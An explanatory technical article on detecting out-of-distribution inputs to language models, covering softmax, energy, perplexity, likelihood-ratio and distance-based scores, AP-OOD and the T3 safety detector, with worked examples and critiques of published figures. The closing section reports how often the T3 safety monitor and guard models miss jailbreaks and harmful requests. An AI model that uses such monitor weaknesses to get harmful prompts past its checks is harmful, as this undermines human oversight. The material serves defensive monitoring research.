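| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max p_c | Classifier | Labelled examples | One run |
| Entropy | −Σ p_c ln p_c | Classifier | Labelled examples | One run |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(f_c) | Classifier | Labelled examples | One run |
| Perplexity | exp(average ℓ_t) | Generative model | Plain text | One run |
| Log likelihood ratio | Σ ℓ_t (fine-tuned) − Σ ℓ_t (pretrained) | Two generative models | Plain in-distribution text for the fine-tuning | Two runs |

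A detector can also compute the top probability and the entropy at each token of a generated reply, treating the whole vocabulary as the list of labels, and average each over the tokens.

### What softmax discards

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established the maximum softmax probability as the baseline score for comparing later methods. Classifiers tend to give their top label less probability on unfamiliar inputs, so the score is useful for ranking inputs by familiarity. The paper also describes it as a misleading measure of confidence when viewed alone.

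Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the labels, so it can differ between inputs with the same maximum probability. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040. In practice, entropy and maximum probability often perform similarly as scores. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.634 for both on a genomics test.

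Neither score changes when the same number is added to every logit. Suppose the shop's classifier gives a message about a late parcel the logits (4, 1, 0), and a message about a tenancy the logits (1, −2, −3). The second list is the first with 3 subtracted throughout. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both messages have a top probability of 0.936 and an entropy of 0.274. But the sums of the exponentials are about 58.3 and 2.90, so the energies are about −4.07 and −1.07, and the tenancy message ranks as more unusual by energy.

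Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed this score and related it to the older one:

ln(max p_c) = energy + largest logit

The log of the top label's probability is the sum of the energy and the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two partly cancels the signal. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a classifier of small photographs gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

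Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, although the loss doesn't require this, since adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Suppose the probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first label is right, and a small training step changes the logits directly. If the step raises the first logit by 0.02 and lowers the others by 0.01 each, the energy falls by about 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.014. Training isn't guaranteed to lower the energy, and we can infer little from this tendency about the final energy of inputs outside the training set.

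With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liu and colleagues set each score's threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Averaged over six OOD sets, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 51.04% with the top probability to 33.01% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90 to 91.88 out of 100, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. When they also trained the classifier to give a large collection of other images high energy, the share of OOD images accepted fell to 3.32%, but this training requires OOD examples.

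*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) compared softmax and energy scores on a classifier of users' text requests. Energy separated unknown requests from known ones better than softmax did, but some unknown requests were still scored as known until the researchers added a training objective to push the energies of the two groups apart.

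### Perplexity and its blind spots

A generative model can score an input without labels because it gives every text a probability. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as an even choice among 7.4 tokens.

There is some evidence that perplexity tracks how familiar a text is from pretraining. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this on OLMo, a language model with a public training corpus, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated closely with how often its short word sequences occurred in the corpus. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable proxy for familiarity when the corpus is not public, at least for short factual statements.

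In longer texts, averaging the loss can hide a few very unlikely tokens. A text of 100 tokens with a loss of 2 each has a perplexity of e², or 7.4. If five of those tokens instead have a loss of 8, which is a probability of about 1 in 3,000 each, the average rises to 2.3 and the perplexity only to 10.0. If fifty tokens instead have a loss of 4, the average is 3 and the perplexity is 20.1. A normal return request with one bizarre phrase therefore looks much more ordinary than a text that is mildly odd throughout. Using the largest loss as the score would catch the phrase, but it would also flag messages with a rare surname or an order number.

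Perplexity also depends more on wording than on subject. "My landlord wants to raise the rent next month. Can he do that?" is off-topic for a shop's chatbot, but each word is likely given the words before it. Even a model fine-tuned on shopping chats keeps most of its general knowledge of English, so the question's perplexity may be modest. "pls cn i retrn teh ketle" is a routine request, but the tokeniser breaks the misspellings into odd fragments, and the model gives each one a low probability. A detector based on perplexity could easily pass the landlord question and flag the kettle request.

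Feng and colleagues apply perplexity to whole conversations, as one possible addition to a guard model. The perplexity of a model's own output instead averages the loss over the tokens of the reply, given the prompt, and in effect measures how sure the model was of what it wrote. When Ren and colleagues tested this on their BBC summariser in 2022, it had an AUROC of 0.909 against Reddit stories but 0.424 against CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the summaries of those OOD articles had lower perplexity than the summaries of BBC articles more often than not. For their translation system, the AUROC was below 0.4 on legal, medical and IT texts and on subtitles.

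A likely reason is that the model chooses its output partly by probability. If an unfamiliar article triggers a stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted", every token in that sentence can have a low loss. Entropy is less affected because it also takes into account the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. On the same kind of summariser, *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 63.75% for output perplexity and 79.30% for entropy, although entropy reached only 59.76% on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

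### Dividing out general fluency

If someone knew both the probability p_in(x) of a text under the in-distribution source and its probability p_out(x) under the OOD source, the best possible test would flag x when

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

is large. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, and "best" means the highest recall for a given false positive rate. Nobody knows p_out, so every method has to assume something. Flagging texts with a low p_in amounts to assuming that p_out is the same for all texts. As a model of what users type, this is terrible, because it treats random characters as just as likely as English.

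Ren and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a *background model*. They trained a network on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on sixty classes discovered after 2016. The probability the network assigned to a sequence separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.626. That probability depended largely on the share of the letters G and C in the sequence, which differs among bacteria but doesn't identify the patterns specific to a known class.

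To remove this influence, they suppose that a sequence consists of a background part B and a semantic part S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(B) p(S). In text, the background would be common function words and the semantic part would be the words that carry the topic. They then train a second network on a corrupted copy of the data, typically with 10% to 20% of the letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys specific patterns but keeps the general statistics. If both networks model the background equally well, then

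ln p(x) − ln p₀(x) = [ln p(B) − ln p₀(B)] + [ln p(S) − ln p₀(S)] ≈ ln p(S) − ln p₀(S)

where p₀ is the background model. The background terms cancel and only the semantic terms remain. This version is higher for familiar sequences, so it needs a change of sign to serve as an OOD score.

The ratio raised the AUROC on the bacteria to 0.755. It made a larger difference on images. A model of clothing photographs gave handwritten digits higher probabilities than clothes, mainly because the digits had more black pixels. The ratio raised the AUROC in that case from 0.089 to 0.994. The researchers tuned the amount of corruption using other OOD examples, so the method still made some assumptions about what OOD data looks like.

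### A fine-tuned model and its pretrained parent

For a fine-tuned language model, a better background model may already exist, namely the pretrained model it came from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, define the score as

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so ln S(x) is the sum, over all tokens, of the fine-tuned model's loss minus the pretrained model's loss. Some invented losses for the shop's assistant show what cancels:

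| Token | Loss, fine-tuned | Loss, pretrained | Contribution to ln S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "teh" | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| "kettle" | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| "landlord" | 7 | 5 | +2 |

Both models assign high probability to fluent grammar and low probability to typos, so grammar and typos don't affect the score much. The score mostly reflects what fine-tuning changed, which is mostly topic and style. The ratio can therefore flag the landlord question and pass the misspelt kettle input, while perplexity does the reverse.

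One might worry that the pretrained model is a poor stand-in for p_out, since its corpus also contains shopping chats. This turns out not to matter in the ideal case. Suppose that a share π of the pretraining text comes from p_in and the rest from some p_rest, and that both models match their distributions perfectly. Then p_pretrained = π p_in + (1 − π) p_rest, and dividing by p_in gives

S = π + (1 − π) × p_rest / p_in

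S rises exactly when p_rest / p_in rises, so if the OOD inputs resemble the rest of the pretraining text, S ranks texts in the same order as the ideal test. The method can fail when the OOD inputs differ from that text.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Gangal and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2020, building a ratio from two small recurrent networks, with the background model trained on random combinations of words. In 2022 Jin and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a fine-tuned copy, but only as a baseline, which did worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned these models with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

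The AUROCs below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. "Likelihood" means flagging texts with a low total probability. In the first five rows, the OOD inputs are other datasets or other kinds of request. In the last four, they are spam, and fine-tuning used only legitimate messages.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
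| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD (assistant requests) | Unsupported requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS (assistant requests) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (requests of 150 kinds) | Unsupported requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate text messages | SMS spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
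| LingSpam emails | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |

The 0.008 is due to length. Total probability shrinks with every token. A forum post of 300 tokens with a loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 600, while a review sentence of ten tokens with a loss of 4 per token has a total loss of 40, so the review sentence looks far more probable. Perplexity averages the loss over tokens and would have ranked this pair correctly, but the study compares the ratio with total likelihood and doesn't report perplexity.

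Differences in length may also inflate the ratio's results here. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on forum posts by 0.3 per token, a 300-token post gets a score of −90, while a short review sentence of any kind scores near zero. The full IMDB reviews are a more convincing test because they are harder to distinguish by length, and the ratio still scored 1.000 on them.

The requests are harder and probably closer to what a deployed assistant receives. On CLINC150, the ratio scored 0.917, higher than the other methods that used no labels, but a method that used the labels for the 150 kinds of request scored 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so many labels carry a lot of information. On SNIPS, with five kinds of ID request, the ratio scored 0.993 and the same labelled method scored 0.978. Detailed labels are worth using when an operator already has them.

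The likelihood ratio works poorly on SMS spam. Spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so their messages don't resemble ordinary pretraining text. Both the in-distribution model and the background model assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels out the signal that would identify the spam. Fine-tuning the background model on examples of spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but spam was then no longer an unknown kind of input.

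Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to using models larger than GPT-2, but their figures don't show performance continuing to improve with size. The 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.915 on CLINC150, about the same as the smaller Llama, and only 0.810 on SMS spam.

### Questions too short to score

A short question has few tokens over which the two models' probabilities can differ. Zhang and colleagues studied this with MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, and with a similar model for law. When they scored the question alone with MetaMath, general-knowledge questions from the BoolQ dataset usually scored as more in-distribution than competition mathematics problems, giving an AUROC of 0.130. This may be because developers often train such models only to produce the answers, in which case fine-tuning gives no advantage in predicting the questions.

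The remedy is to have the fine-tuned model answer first and include the answer in the score. MetaMath's answers to unfamiliar questions can be strange. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it responded that 30 states have them, calculated that this was 60% of the states, and gave 30 as the final answer. Scoring the answer conditional on the question raised the AUROC on BoolQ to 0.751.

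But the best choice of score changed with the model. For the law model, on the same BoolQ questions, scoring the answer given the question produced an AUROC of 0.131, while scoring the answer on its own produced 0.888. The paper recommends scoring the answer on its own on the grounds that the AUROC always exceeded 0.5, but the supplementary results include an AUROC of 0.496 for the larger MetaMath model on SQuAD questions. Without some OOD questions to test on, an operator would have no good way to choose between the scores. The method also has to generate an answer before it can reject a question.

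### What has followed

Neither of the two 2026 works that discuss the ratio reruns it. Yang and colleagues list it in their survey, next to a separate finding that fine-tuning on ID data can improve OOD detection in Llama models. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that the method is computationally prohibitive and assumes the base model covers all anomalies. They don't include it among the baselines they list.

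The SMS spam shows that the objection about coverage is right. The objection about extra storage and compute seems overstated for an operator who fine-tuned with LoRA. Switching off the added weights recovers the pretrained model, so the operator doesn't need to store a second large model, only to run the input through a second time without generating any text. The burden would be heavier for a very large model or one whose original weights are gone.

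*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) independently supports the cancellation argument, using the related problem of detecting AI-written text. Detectors that use a text's absolute probability tend to wrongly flag informal human writing. As the researchers gradually restored a denominator representing expected probability, the AUROC for this mistaken flagging fell from 0.78 to 0.51, close to chance. The pattern held with three sizes of GPT-2. However, the corrected score was worse at detecting text from different AI generators, which shows that a ratio can remove useful signal along with the nuisance, much as it did with the spammers' spelling.

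The figures for the score that compares the pretrained and fine-tuned models still come from models several generations old. They are a good reason to try the score, but not to assume it will reach an AUROC near 1 on a current assistant's traffic.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many operators reach a model through an interface that returns text and perhaps the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens at each position of the reply. With those probabilities, an operator knows the top probability exactly but can only calculate a range for the entropy. If the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the remaining 0.03 might sit on very few tokens or be spread over 100,000, so the entropy is between about 1.19 and 1.54 nats. Energy can't be calculated, because converting logits to probabilities removes their overall size. Input perplexity can't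 be calculated either, because it needs the probabilities of the user's own tokens and the interface reports only on the reply.

If a model doesn't provide probabilities, one can estimate them by sampling. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes this for closed models and reports that, at the time, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not provide log probabilities. For each position, one gives the model the text so far, samples the next token m times, and counts how often the actual token comes up. The share of matches replaces the true probability in the perplexity formula.

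This takes many samples and is least accurate for unlikely tokens, which matter most for detection. With 100 samples per position, a text of 100 tokens takes 10,000 samples. Even then, a token with a loss of 8 would most likely never come up, so its estimated probability would be zero and the perplexity infinite. Setting a minimum probability avoids this, but then all tokens that never come up get the same estimate. The method also requires an interface that continues a given text, and a chat interface may answer the text instead.

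A simpler workaround is to score inputs with a different model. The shop could fine-tune a small open model on its past customer messages, then compute each input's likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained one. This measures how unfamiliar an input is compared with the shop's past messages, regardless of which model writes the replies, but it can't show what was missing from the closed model's training data.

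### Asking the model

The easiest option is to ask a language model whether an input is unfamiliar, but this can mean two different questions. The model can answer "Is this message about an order, a product or a return?" by reading the message. Answering "Is this message unlike your training data?" also requires information about the training data, which the prompt doesn't contain.

Published tests mostly concern the first kind. *AD-LLM* (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with 18 conventional methods on five text datasets, each with one category treated as the anomaly. *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) gave four models information about a text in a network and its neighbours, and asked whether the text was anomalous. A model can do well on either test by comparing topics. The anomalous category may be common in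 the model's pretraining data, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model can recognise gaps in its own training.

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) use a method closer to self-report. After the model answers, they ask it follow-up questions and record the probabilities of its responses. They then train a linear model to predict from these probabilities whether the original answer was correct. The linear model sometimes outperformed linear predictors that had access to the language model's internal activations, which suggests that responses to questions can carry useful information even if nobody takes them at face value. Because the method predicts correctness rather than unfamiliarity, using it for OOD detection would require training the linear model on OOD examples.

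Researchers could test familiarity ratings directly by asking a model with a public training corpus to rate how familiar various texts are, then comparing the ratings with how often similar wording occurs in the corpus. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* made the equivalent comparison for perplexity. Without such evidence for familiarity ratings, an operator who wants to use prompting has better reason to give the model a written description of the deployment's purpose and ask whether the message fits it.

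## Scoring an input from hidden representations

A classifier can give the same probabilities to two messages that it represents quite differently. The shop's classifier might give "returns" a probability of 0.99 both for "Can I return the kettle?" and for "Can my landlord return to the flat while I am away?" In its last step, the classifier computes these probabilities from a hidden representation of the message, which consists of perhaps a thousand numbers. That step keeps only what helps it choose among three labels, but the hidden representation may still reflect that one message is about a kettle and the other about a tenancy.

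Distance-based detectors compare this representation with those of familiar texts. Most of them need no labels, and they work on generative models as well as on classifiers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect reference texts, such as 10,000 past customer messages.
2. Run each text through a model and keep the token vectors from one layer.
3. Reduce each text's token vectors to a single vector, usually their average.
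4. Fit a description of the resulting cloud of vectors, such as its centre and spread.
5. Turn each new input into a vector in the same way and measure how far it lies from the cloud.

If a few hundred of the past customers asked about their landlords, new questions about landlords will get low scores unless someone first removes the old ones from the reference texts. Estimating how the texts' representations spread in 1,024 dimensions also takes more than a thousand texts. With fewer, the formula for Mahalanobis distance, below, can't be computed.

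Choosing a layer is mostly trial and error. Early layers tend to reflect individual words and later ones more of the context, while the last few are geared towards the model's output. You can avoid choosing by averaging the token vectors from every intermediate layer, a method Lang and colleagues attribute to a 2022 paper by Chen and others.

If a model has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, the vectors can come from either. Reading them from the encoder takes much less computation if the system will reject many inputs. Hofmann and colleagues timed a summariser on batches of 32 texts. The encoder took 28 milliseconds, computing a Mahalanobis score took half a millisecond, and writing the summaries took 35 seconds.

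Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, but it is specialised for predicting the next token. Averaging the vectors uses every token but has a drawback, discussed below.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although familiar texts vary far more in some directions than in others. *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this. If μ is the average of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary on each axis and how the axes vary together, the distance of a vector z is

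d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

When the axes are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is found by dividing each squared deviation by the variance on that axis, adding the results and taking the square root. Suppose the cloud is centred at (0, 0) and has variance 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both an ordinary distance of 3 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(9/9) = 1 and √(9/1) = 3. If the first axis roughly tracked message length and the second tracked topic, a long message at (3, 0) would look normal, while an off-topic message at (0, 3) would look unusual.

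The covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so their values usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) fits this pattern and has a distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) does not and has a distance of 3.16.

The correction can improve detection substantially. In one test by Ganguly and colleagues on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance from the centre.

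Mahalanobis distance assumes that the familiar texts form a single cloud, roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction). For a true Gaussian, a greater distance always means a lower probability density. But suppose the shop's messages form two tight clusters, one around −10 on some axis and one around 10. The centre is then at 0, where there are no messages, and an input that lands there gets a distance of zero. An operator with labels can fix this by giving each class its own centre and using the distance to the nearest one.

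### Relative distance, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

*Relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to a second cloud, fitted to general text:

relative distance = d²(z, reference cloud) − d²(z, background cloud)

Ren and colleagues used the relative distance for text generation in their 2022 work on the BBC summariser. For Gaussian clouds it is, apart from a constant, twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it works for the same reason as the likelihood ratio between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model. Suppose the reference cloud has a variance of 1 on both axes, while the background cloud has a variance of 1 on the first axis and 25 on the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the reference cloud, but their squared distances from the background are 9 and 0.36. Subtracting these gives relative distances of 0 and 8.64, so only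 the second point looks out of distribution. The first point is as unusual for general text as it is for the reference data, which might also be true of a badly misspelt kettle request.

Relative distance assumes that OOD inputs resemble the background, and its results depend on whether they do. With web text as the background, Hofmann and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC on the summariser's inputs from 88.4 to 93.3 out of 100, but lowered the AUROC on a translation system's legal texts from 60.5 to 30.1. Relative to web text, the legal texts generally scored as closer to the training data than in-distribution inputs did.

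*Cosine similarity* compares only the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a similarity of 1. An OOD score can be 1 minus the input's similarity to the centre or to the closest reference text. This assumes that a vector's direction represents the meaning of the text and that its length doesn't matter. When every vector has a length of 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

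Cosine similarity works badly if all vectors share a large common component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. According to Ganguly and colleagues, the representations in earlier language models lay in narrow cones like this, while those in large models spread out more evenly.

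*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the new vector to its kth closest reference vector. It assumes nothing about the cloud's overall shape, so with the two clusters above it gives an input at 0 a distance of about 10 instead of zero. However, it assumes that every legitimate input has close neighbours in the reference set, and a rare but routine request, such as one about engraving a kettle, may have none. With k = 1, a single stray landlord question in the reference set makes all similar questions look familiar.

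Neither nearest-neighbour nor Mahalanobis distance is better in every case. Hofmann and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 80.4 for nearest neighbours and 88.4 for Mahalanobis on the summariser's inputs. On its outputs, nearest neighbours did slightly better, at 88.5 against 86.0.

### What averaging hides

Averaging the token vectors can hide an anomaly by diluting it, a problem that also affects perplexity. If one token vector in a 100-token message lies 10 units from where it should be, the average moves by only 0.1.

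The other is cancellation, which Hofmann and colleagues illustrate with texts of two tokens. Every familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The OOD tokens are all far from the familiar ones, but every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate the two groups.

Their method, AP-OOD, starts by rewriting squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions:

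d²(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z − wⱼ·μ)²

In the example with variances of 9 and 1, the directions are w₁ = (1/3, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The point (3, 0) contributes 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second.

AP-OOD then replaces the average z with a separate weighted average for each direction w. A token's weight is the softmax of β(w·token) over the text's tokens. When β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance. With a larger β, the tokens that point furthest along w dominate the average. This weighting is called *attention pooling* because language models use the same kind of weighting to combine information from different tokens.

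In this example, each text has two tokens, w = (1, 1), and β = 1. In a familiar text, w·token is 2 for one token and −2 for the other. The softmax gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. In an OOD text, w·token is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. AP-OOD pools all the tokens in the reference texts the same way, which here also gives 1.93. The squared difference from this reference value is 0 for the familiar text and 3.72 for the OOD text.

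The remaining task is to find useful directions. The language model stays fixed while AP-OOD adjusts the vectors w to minimise

average of d² over the reference texts − Σⱼ ln ‖wⱼ‖²

The first term favours directions in which familiar texts closely match the pooled reference. The second stops the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. After 1,000 training steps, d² is the OOD score.

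In the setting that Hofmann and colleagues call unsupervised, AP-OOD trains only on ID texts. But they chose β and the number of directions by testing detection on a separate collection (general web text for summarisation), so an operator would still need some outside data. In the supervised setting, AP-OOD also trains on the outside texts and learns to give them large distances.

### How well AP-OOD works

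For summarisation, the ID data were BBC articles, and the OOD data came from other news publishers, Reddit and chat dialogues. English–French translation had eight OOD sets, including legal, medical and IT texts. *Deep SVDD*, one of the baselines, trains a small network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. The table gives averages for the unsupervised setting. "Missed" is the false positive rate reported by Hofmann and colleagues, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through.

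| Method | Summarisation: AUROC | Summarisation: missed | Translation: AUROC | Translation: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, input | 88.4 | 39.7% | 71.0 | 80.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, input | 80.4 | 60.6% | 71.0 | 80.3% |
| Deep SVDD, input | 91.6 | 27.8% | 69.7 | 83.1% |
| AP-OOD, input | 98.9 | 4.7% | 74.8 | 75.3% |
| Perplexity, output | 63.8 | 63.2% | 72.3 | 77.1% |
| Entropy, output | 79.3 | 56.3% | 69.1 | 77.9% |
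| Mahalanobis, output | 86.0 | 41.5% | 71.5 | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbour, output | 88.5 | 39.0% | 74.4 | 81.1% |
| Deep SVDD, output | 88.3 | 32.3% | 69.2 | 85.7% |
| AP-OOD, output | 96.4 | 16.3% | 77.4 | 70.4% |

The improvement on summarisation is large, and it is largest on the hardest set, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the share missed fell from 74.2% with Deep SVDD to 12.9%. The best evidence that the pooling is responsible is a test with β = 0, which trains the same kind of detector on plain averages. That detector's average AUROC was 84.1, compared with 99.0 at β = 0.25.

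AP-OOD is also ahead on translation, but it misses 70% of OOD inputs, which makes it of little use. Perplexity does about as well as the distance methods there. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because a sentence has few correct translations, whereas an article has many good summaries, so a translation model's uncertainty depends less on how many answers are acceptable. Perplexity's results on translation are inconsistent, since it scored 91 on IT texts in their tests but less than 40 when Ren and colleagues measured it in 2022.

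Outside data narrows the differences between methods. With 10,000 web texts to train on, AP-OOD missed 0.1% of the OOD inputs to the summariser, and an ordinary classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web texts missed 1.0%. An operator with a good collection of outside text may therefore not need attention pooling.

It is less clear whether AP-OOD would catch a single bizarre phrase in an otherwise normal message. When Hofmann and colleagues examined which tokens got the most weight in OOD outputs, they could rarely trace the anomaly to one token or a small group. The method may mostly detect differences spread over the whole text.

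The only test on a decoder-only language model used Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 86.7, compared with 77.6 for perplexity and 67.8 for Mahalanobis. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, AP-OOD still missed 56% of the OOD texts, and perplexity missed 59%.

### How fine-tuning changes the distances

A distance depends on the model that produced the vectors, and fine-tuning changes those vectors. Training the shop's classifier moves messages with the same label closer together and messages with different labels further apart, which can help a detector. For example, a request for gift wrapping fits none of the three labels, so it may land in the gap between three tight clusters, whereas the original model would have put it among other shopping requests.

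Some methods widen these gaps on purpose. Lang and colleagues describe several that use *contrastive* training, in which the loss directly rewards the model for giving similar vectors to texts with the same label and dissimilar vectors to texts with different labels.

The same training can also remove a distinction that the detector relies on. The classifier doesn't have to distinguish shopping from housing to sort messages into orders, products and returns. If it learns to rely on the word "return", it may place the landlord question in the middle of the "returns" cluster, where a distance-based score can't detect it. The original model would probably have kept the two topics separate.

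Whether fine-tuning helps or hurts detection seems to depend on the kind of shift. A 2023 study by Uppaal and others, cited by Lang and colleagues, found that pretrained models detected OOD texts from a different dataset better without fine-tuning. Ganguly and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning paradox". In their account, a pretrained model groups texts into clean clusters by domain, and fine-tuning breaks up those clusters, so OOD texts can fall into the new gaps and go undetected. Fine-tuning on detailed labels helps more when the OOD texts are new kinds of request within the same domain.

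How much fine-tuning harms detection also depends on the score. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks one axis to a tenth of its size for all texts. A text that stood out on that axis now hardly does in Euclidean distance. Its Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the cloud is refitted after fine-tuning, because the spread along that axis shrinks by the same factor. Refitting therefore corrects for any simple stretching or squeezing, but it can't separate texts that the model now maps to the same place.

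The training objective may matter too. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models generatively instead of adding a classifier. This keeps the objective close to that of pretraining.

An operator can avoid the problem by taking the vectors from a model not fine-tuned for the task, but the distances then give no information about the deployed model.

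### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* (T3) applies this approach to safety. Ganguly and colleagues collect only safe text and treat a departure from it as a sign of danger. They argue that attackers keep inventing new kinds of harmful prompts, so a description of safe use should stay useful longer than a list of known attacks.

"Typical" has a technical meaning here. In a Gaussian cloud with 1,024 dimensions and a variance of 1 on each axis, nearly every point is about 32 units from the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found the same hollow shape in the vectors of 10,000 ordinary instructions. A text at the centre would be atypical, but its Mahalanobis distance would be zero, so T3 uses a prompt's neighbours instead.

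It uses three *sentence encoders*, which are models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just big enough to reach that prompt's kth nearest neighbour in the reference set. It then computes four features for a new prompt:

- *Precision* is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
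- *Density* depends on how many of the balls contain it.
- *Recall* uses a ball around the new prompt itself, which reaches to its kth nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested. It is the share of reference prompts inside that ball, and is unrelated to a detector's recall.
- *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Three encoders with four features each give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a model to the numbers from safe prompts, either a mixture of Gaussians or a *one-class SVM*, which draws a boundary around most of the data. Prompts that fit this model poorly get higher scores.

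The safe data are about 40,000 prompts from public instruction collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The table shows the error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report for the one-class SVM version on eight sets of harmful text, next to those of the best alternative in their tables. The alternatives are Google's Perspective API, which rates toxicity, and two guard models, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard.

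| Harmful texts | T3 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 25.2% | 14.8% (LlamaGuard) |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 45.4% | 66.9% (LlamaGuard) |
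| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (LlamaGuard) |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective) |

Ganguly and colleagues define this rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the reported figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. OR-Bench had 1,500 safe test prompts and 600 harmful ones, and T3's rate was 25.17%. That matches 151 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions, the rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. If the figures are shares of harmful prompts missed, T3 misses 2% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts, and the results don't directly support the paper's claim of far fewer false alarms.

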